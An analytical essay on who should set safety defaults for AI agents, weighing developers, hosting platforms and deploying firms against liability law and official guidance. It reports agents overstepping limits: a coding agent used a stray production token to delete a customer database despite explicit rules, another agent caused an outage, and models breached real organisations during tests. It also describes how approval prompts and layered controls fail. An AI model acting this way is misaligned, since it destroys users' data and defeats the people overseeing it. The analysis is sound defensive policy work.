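Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real companies during evaluations in 2026, and the incidents were blamed on misconfigured test environments. In Anthropic's case, Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Whoever builds such a test, whether the model's developer or a contractor, sets the boundary and for that purpose acts as the deploying organisation. The model is told to attack something in these tests, so its own restraint is a poor safeguard, and the sandbox has to separate the practice target from everyone else's systems. The configuration was therefore probably at fault, but the people who ran the test are still responsible for it. The model's behaviour matters too if it had clear signs that a target was real and carried on.

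### Which defaults would have stopped the harm?

For PocketOS and Kiro, the controls that would have prevented or limited the harm belonged to several owners:

| Case | Default that would have helped | Who owned it | Cost | Did published propensity evidence give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that can manage domains and nothing else | Railway | Building finer scopes and moving customers to them | Yes: Opus 4.6 had used a stray token |
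| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on deletion through the API | Railway | Storage, and trouble for some scripts | In part; human error was reason enough |
| PocketOS | No production token where the agent can read it | PocketOS | Fetching the token each time someone needs it | Yes: the same finding |
| PocketOS | A person's approval before a command reaches an outside service | Cursor by default; PocketOS if it changed the setting | More interruptions | Yes: written rules had not stopped overreach |
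| PocketOS | A recent backup outside Railway | PocketOS | Storage and regular checks | Not needed; any hosting failure is a reason |
| Kiro | A narrower role for the agent than for the engineer | Amazon, as deploying organisation | Defining the role, and some blocked repairs | None identified |
| Kiro | A second person's approval for production changes | Amazon, as deploying organisation | Slower repairs | None identified |
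| Kiro | Approval for deletions that a user can't turn off | Amazon, as maker of the agent | No unattended deletions | None identified |

The backup would have limited the loss but not prevented the deletion. Each of the other controls would probably have prevented it by itself, so the shares of blame don't add up to 100%. The easiest for PocketOS was to move the token, which would have taken a few minutes for someone who knew that the file was there and what the token could do. Crane says he did not know what it could do.

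Anthropic is not in the table because it controlled none of these settings. It could have trained the model to stop and ask when the credential did not match, which would have reduced *a*. It had also published the most relevant warning more than two months earlier, in the Opus 4.6 system card. The card's findings on the misplaced token and on overreach despite instructions closely match the PocketOS failure.

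There is no sign that they influenced how PocketOS set up its agent. Crane argued that nobody could accuse him of using a cheap model, because he was paying for "the best model the industry sells" and had given it explicit safety rules. He was treating the model's capability as evidence of how it would behave. Even if he had read the system card, he would not have learned from it that a token for managing domains could delete his database. PocketOS needed both what Anthropic had published about the model and the information Railway had about the token.

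The warning for Kiro is harder to assess. Neither Amazon's rebuttal nor The Decoder names the model Kiro was running, and the Opus 4.6 card came out two months after the December 2025 outage, so AWS engineers could not have used it at the time.

### The problem of hindsight

A table like this one makes prevention look easier than it was, because it starts from the harm and lists only the controls that match it. Before April, Crane could have worried about a stolen laptop, a faulty software update or a failed payment system, each of which would have needed different precautions. Suppose that 10,000 companies leave a similar token within an agent's reach and that one of them loses its database in a given year. If replacing the token with something safer takes a day, preventing that one loss takes 10,000 days of work. That may still be worthwhile, but 9,999 of the companies would see no benefit.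 Nobody can calculate the real ratio from published incidents, because companies whose agents never touch a stray token don't write posts about it.

It is fairer to judge each party by the dangers it had already recognised. Before the incident, Railway had built a 48-hour delay into its dashboard, so it had decided that customers needed a way to reverse a deletion, but it had left the API without one. An AWS employee later called the outages "entirely foreseeable", which could be hindsight, but AWS already had a rule that normally required a second person to approve such changes. PocketOS had told its agent not to take destructive actions, so it had considered the possibility, but it relied on the model to obey.

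There was also a precedent in summer 2025, when a service from Replit, an AI coding company, deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission, according to The Information. The same outlet reported that the software company Rubrik was testing a kind of "undo" button for malfunctioning agents. By April 2026, a hosting company or a harness maker could reasonably have been expected to know that agents sometimes delete live data. A small rental software firm had less reason to follow such news and could more reasonably assume that the companies selling it these tools were following it.

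## Which party should set the default?

Several companies could have prevented the PocketOS and Kiro failures, but this doesn't establish which of them should have. The model developer, the tool platform or the deploying organisation could be responsible for the default, or each could set a limit on the part it controls.

### The model developer

Most customers keep whatever default they receive, so the argument for the developer is that the default should come from the party that knows most about how the agent misbehaves. The developer has the test results, and if it also makes the harness, it can change the setting for every customer in one update. For example, Anthropic had seen a model fake a keypress, and auto mode now blocks agents from sending keystrokes to their own window, a rule few administrators would think to add.

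However, a developer may know its model well but know nothing about the systems a customer connects to it. For example, a token that can delete a live database looks much like one that can delete a test database when it appears in a command. The developer also earns more when customers let agents run for longer, so it may prefer fewer interruptions than a cautious customer needs.

Supporters of this position can reply that some useful rules don't depend on what a credential can damage. A harness could let an agent use only the credentials its user supplied for the task, which would have stopped the PocketOS agent whatever the token could do. But this rule is hard for a classifier to enforce, and it doesn't cover customers who build their own harness.

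### The tool platform

The argument for letting the platform set the default is that its limits still apply when the model, the harness and the user all fail. Those limits also protect against careless employees and thieves.

But the platform receives the request without the reason for it. A command to delete a volume looks the same whether the user wanted it or the agent guessed, and a confirmation prompt doesn't help if the agent can answer it.

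Platforms can partly avoid this problem by choosing protections that work whatever the user intended. A 48-hour delay barely inconveniences a customer who meant to delete something and may let one who didn't recover it. This is a good case for letting platforms set the default for deletion. The case is weaker for payments and messages, where a delay is a nuisance.

### The deploying organisation

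The deploying organisation knows which data matters, issues the credentials and suffers when something goes wrong. If vendors always paid for the damage, customers would have less reason to keep backups. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

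An organisation can be accountable yet lack the evidence or staff to choose well. Surveys found that many companies don't know who owns their agents or what those agents can access. The organisation also doesn't bear the whole loss. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms and their customers faced a weekend of disruption.

IMDA acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. It advises organisations to ask suppliers for disclosures, narrow API keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do. A large customer can follow this advice more easily than a small one, which usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms. A small firm can still keep a credential away from an agent, but only if it knows the credential exists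 and is dangerous.

### A ceiling on each layer

Alternatively, each party could limit its own layer, so that none of them needs to know everything. Suppose the harness, the platform and the organisation each set a limit that fails to block one dangerous action in ten. If these failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three.

In practice, the misses may share a cause. If all three parties assume that somebody reads the approval prompts, and that assumption makes all three ceilings fail in one case in 20, the combined miss rate is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher than if the misses were independent. Each party may also relax because it expects the others to be careful, and each can blame the others afterwards. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries describe a similar problem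 within a single system. When several agents contribute to a payment, it can be hard to determine which component or design choice caused an error.

Separate ceilings can also permit a dangerous combination, as Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, explains. One agent may be able to influence another by writing to something the other reads, and so make indirect use of its permissions. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and its departments below. If the lowest branch containing two resources is *D* levels below the root, and *F* is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2, the distance between them is:

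$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Suppose an engineering agent can change code and write to a ticket queue, and a payroll agent reads both that queue and salary records. Code and salary records share only the root, so *D* is 0 and, with the highest multiplier, *d* is 1. If both agents could reach only resources inside the finance department, *D* would be at least 1 and *d* at most 0.25. A company with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first pair for review but not the second.

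Parisel leaves the threshold to the owner of the company's security policy. A vendor would struggle to set it, because the right threshold depends on how the company is organised and how much risk it accepts. The method shows what a configuration might allow rather than what agents do, so some flagged pairs will be harmless.

The best way to address the worry about shared duties is to give each party a named duty and make one party responsible for the combination. The deploying organisation is the natural choice because it alone can see all the connections. But it can do this only if the developer and the platform tell it what their own layers fail to stop.

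### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a general way to choose between parties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. This often means placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

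Applied to agents, the test gives different answers for different parts of the problem. Information about a model's tendencies is cheapest for the developer to produce. If a model overreaches at a rate *r* in some situation, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs *n* runs, where:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Anthropic measured a 0.3% rate of destructive actions for Mythos Preview in simulated production. At that rate, the test takes about 1,000 runs. If 10,000 customers each did the test, they would need ten million runs in total, whereas the developer can do it once and publish the result.

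The platform can often enforce permissions with the least work. A hosting company can add a read-only token once and offer it to every customer. Without one, each customer has to build something like Gusto's proxy and make sure that no agent can bypass it.

The deploying organisation can most easily get the context needed to set defaults, because its staff know which database is live and which supplier is waiting for a payment. A vendor would have to ask every customer or guess, and wrong guesses would either block useful work or allow harm.

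These answers also depend on each other. Moving the token was easy, which suggests that PocketOS was the cheapest cost avoider, but PocketOS first needed to know what the token could do. Railway could have shown this on the page where customers create tokens. The easiest solution was probably for Railway to provide the information and PocketOS to act on it, which is hard to achieve by blaming only one of them.

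Calabresi's test identifies who should have an incentive to act, but it doesn't create the incentive. A platform that loses little when a customer's data disappears may postpone a cheap improvement for years unless customers leave, a contract makes it pay or the law holds it liable.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

Cloud companies already divide responsibility for security with their customers. Under Amazon's shared responsibility model, AWS secures the underlying infrastructure, including its buildings, hardware and the software that separates customers. Customers secure what they put on it, including their data and access settings. The division varies by service. Customers who rent a virtual machine update its operating system themselves, while AWS does this for users of its managed databases.

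This is a useful model for agents because it assigns each task to a specific party. It also shows that the provider's default matters even when the customer is responsible for the setting. Customers of S3, Amazon's file storage service, were responsible for deciding who could read their files, and some exposed them to the public by mistake. In April 2023, AWS began to block public access to all new S3 storage areas by default. Customers were still responsible for the setting, but those who left it unchanged were now safer.

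The comparison also fails because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the customer's harness, instructions and tools, so the model developer can't make the kind of promise about it that a cloud provider can make about isolation. A cloud provider can promise that one customer's machine won't read another's memory, and auditors can check how it enforces this.

The cloud model also usually describes two parties with a contract between them, but an agent may involve several companies that have no agreement with each other. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, makers of the agent system, tool providers, deployers and end users.

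### What official bodies recommend

US standards for AI agents are at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in February to develop them, covering identity, security and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has also released a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation.

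NIST's more specific advice is mainly for AI laboratories. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST's AI standards centre and two security agencies, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". ("Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to change the term.)

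The practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* include least-privilege access, strict lists of permitted network addresses and a way to stop agents quickly. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. This puts the duty on whoever runs the agent, which is often the developer during a training run or test.

National Law Review calls NIST's document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but NSA and CISA had already helped write the international guidance in May. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the NIST document for leaving victims exposed. Responsibility in ordinary deployments remains unsettled too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop stressed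 the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

The May guidance covers ordinary deployments and divides the work by stage. Its advice on design is mainly for agent developers, its advice on development for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. Fail-safe defaults appear in the advice on both development and deployment, so the agencies don't leave them to customers alone. At deployment, an agent should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

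The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide when an agent needs human approval. They say high-impact actions should always require it, and give network access and the deletion of critical records as examples of where to add a checkpoint. Codex's June default is closer to this advice than Claude Code's auto mode, which can approve network commands without asking anyone. Anthropic could reply that people approve nearly every prompt, but the agencies would still want a person to review the most serious actions.

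The agencies encourage people to share evaluation findings, but they do not ask model developers to tell customers how often a model exceeds its authority. An operator could follow the guidance in full and still not have this information.

IMDA published the current version of Singapore's framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that agents have least privilege by default, with a clear procedure for getting more access. Under the framework, senior leaders set limits on the data agents can use, product teams build and test the agents, and security teams define basic safeguards.

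The framework's treatment of OpenClaw shows a weakness in relying on deployers. IMDA describes the open-source agent's settings as "permissive by default" and advises organisations to tighten them. The advice is sensible, but it helps only organisations that read it, and each one has to make the same corrections. The maker could change the default once for all new users.

### Liability under EU law

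The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives software makers a legal reason to care about defaults. It treats software, including software that runs online, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

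The directive has no separate rule for default settings. A court would ask whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its instructions, its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements. Foreseeable use can include mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A company whose agent deletes personal files could therefore struggle to argue that the user should have read an approval prompt that came after dozens of others. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

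A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in an update, which matters when a vendor changes the default for existing users. But releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This partly answers the objection that shared duties leave nobody responsible. A model developer could be among the liable companies if its model was a defective component of the product.

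However, the directive would not have helped PocketOS. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A business that loses its customer database has to rely on its contracts or other national laws. The directive therefore gives makers of coding agents little incentive to prevent the losses their business customers are most likely to suffer.

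### Should an agent have less access than its user?

IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, goes further in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He argues that an agent should not automatically receive all of its user's privileges, because it may complete a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting them.

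An employer gives an employee access partly because it trusts the employee's judgement. A manager who can open every personnel file normally won't read them all to answer a question about holidays, but an agent might search them in seconds. The manager's access is therefore a reasonable maximum for the agent but a poor default. Scott's company sells products for controlling access to data, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

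The main objection is that tight defaults encourage people to bypass them. Suppose that an agent causes 10 units of harm a year with no checks, 3 under a moderate default and 1 under a strict one. If a share *s* of users bypass the default, the average harm *H* is:

$$H = (1-s) \times h + s \times 10$$

Here *h* is the harm among users who keep the default. If 5% of users bypass the moderate default, the average harm is 3.35, and the strict default does better only if fewer than about 26% bypass it. These numbers are invented, but a bypass rate near 26% is realistic, since users bypassed the original prompts in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions.

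Limiting how far employees can bypass the default can reduce the problem, but they may then use an unapproved product. A better arrangement combines a narrow default with a quick way to get more access for one task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend starting agents with little access and expanding it as operators learn how they behave. Gradual expansion helps only if somebody reviews the evidence of the agents' behaviour, and many firms have no one to do it.

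### A five-person firm with a bought coding agent

Imagine a firm of five that uses another company's coding agent and keeps its customers' data with a hosting provider. Compare it with a bank that calls a model through an API and has built its own harness:

| Control | Who sets it for the firm | Who sets it for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Credential scope | The hosting provider and code host decide what is possible; the firm chooses among the options | The bank, for its own systems; outside services decide for theirs |
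| Tools exposed | The maker of the agent and any tool servers, by default | The bank |
| Sandbox | The maker of the agent, by default | The bank |
| Approval policy | The maker of the agent, by default | The bank |

The firm could in theory take charge of everything itself. Studying ten new models a year, at four hours each, would take one person a full working week before anyone changed a setting. The international guidance also recommends red-team exercises, outside reviews and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, which are beyond most firms of this size.

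The agent's maker is a better choice to set the sandbox and approval policy, because the firm will probably keep the defaults it receives. The hosting provider should limit what a forgotten token can do and delay deletions. All five people at the firm may be administrators, so a permission ceiling that administrators can remove offers less protection here, and the deletion delay should apply to them too.

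The firm itself should still keep live credentials off computers where agents run, store a backup with another company and check that it can restore the backup. In the international guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and this advice may be more useful to the firm than the long lists of controls. The firm could follow it by letting the agent write code but not access the live system, which requires little expertise as long as no stray credential gives the agent access anyway.

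### A bank with its own harness

Because the bank built its own harness, it gets none of the developer's default permissions. The bank is also the tool platform for its internal systems, so it can create a narrow credential without waiting for a supplier. The case for having the deploying organisation set the default is therefore much stronger here.

IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a private bank, limits agents that help investigate where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract information, draft a memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people validate the results and make the decisions. These limits reduce what a model can do when it overreaches, however often that happens. They would be less suitable for an agent that has to repair a payment system during an outage.

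For such work, the bank could adapt a method from Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework. Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and permissions. Dayos lets the agent handle requests for access without an engineer because it considers them fully reversible. The bank might disagree, since it can withdraw an employee's access to a client's file but can't undo what the employee has already read.

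The bank still needs the developer's evidence, along with tests in its own harness. If 3,000 realistic test runs produced no overreach, the bank could be about 95% confident that the agent would overreach in fewer than one in 1,000 runs under those conditions. It would have to repeat the tests after a model upgrade, which a bank can afford. It may also be large enough to negotiate a contract that requires the developer to share test results and give notice of changes.

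Even within the bank, "the deploying organisation" includes several groups. Scott points out in his interview with Help Net Security that a security team can assess risks but may not know whether a particular dataset is appropriate for a task. The data's owners are more likely to know, so they could decide what each agent may read, within a ceiling set by the security team. Somebody also needs authority over agents across departments, because the owner of the payroll data may not know that an engineering agent can write to a queue that the payroll agent reads.
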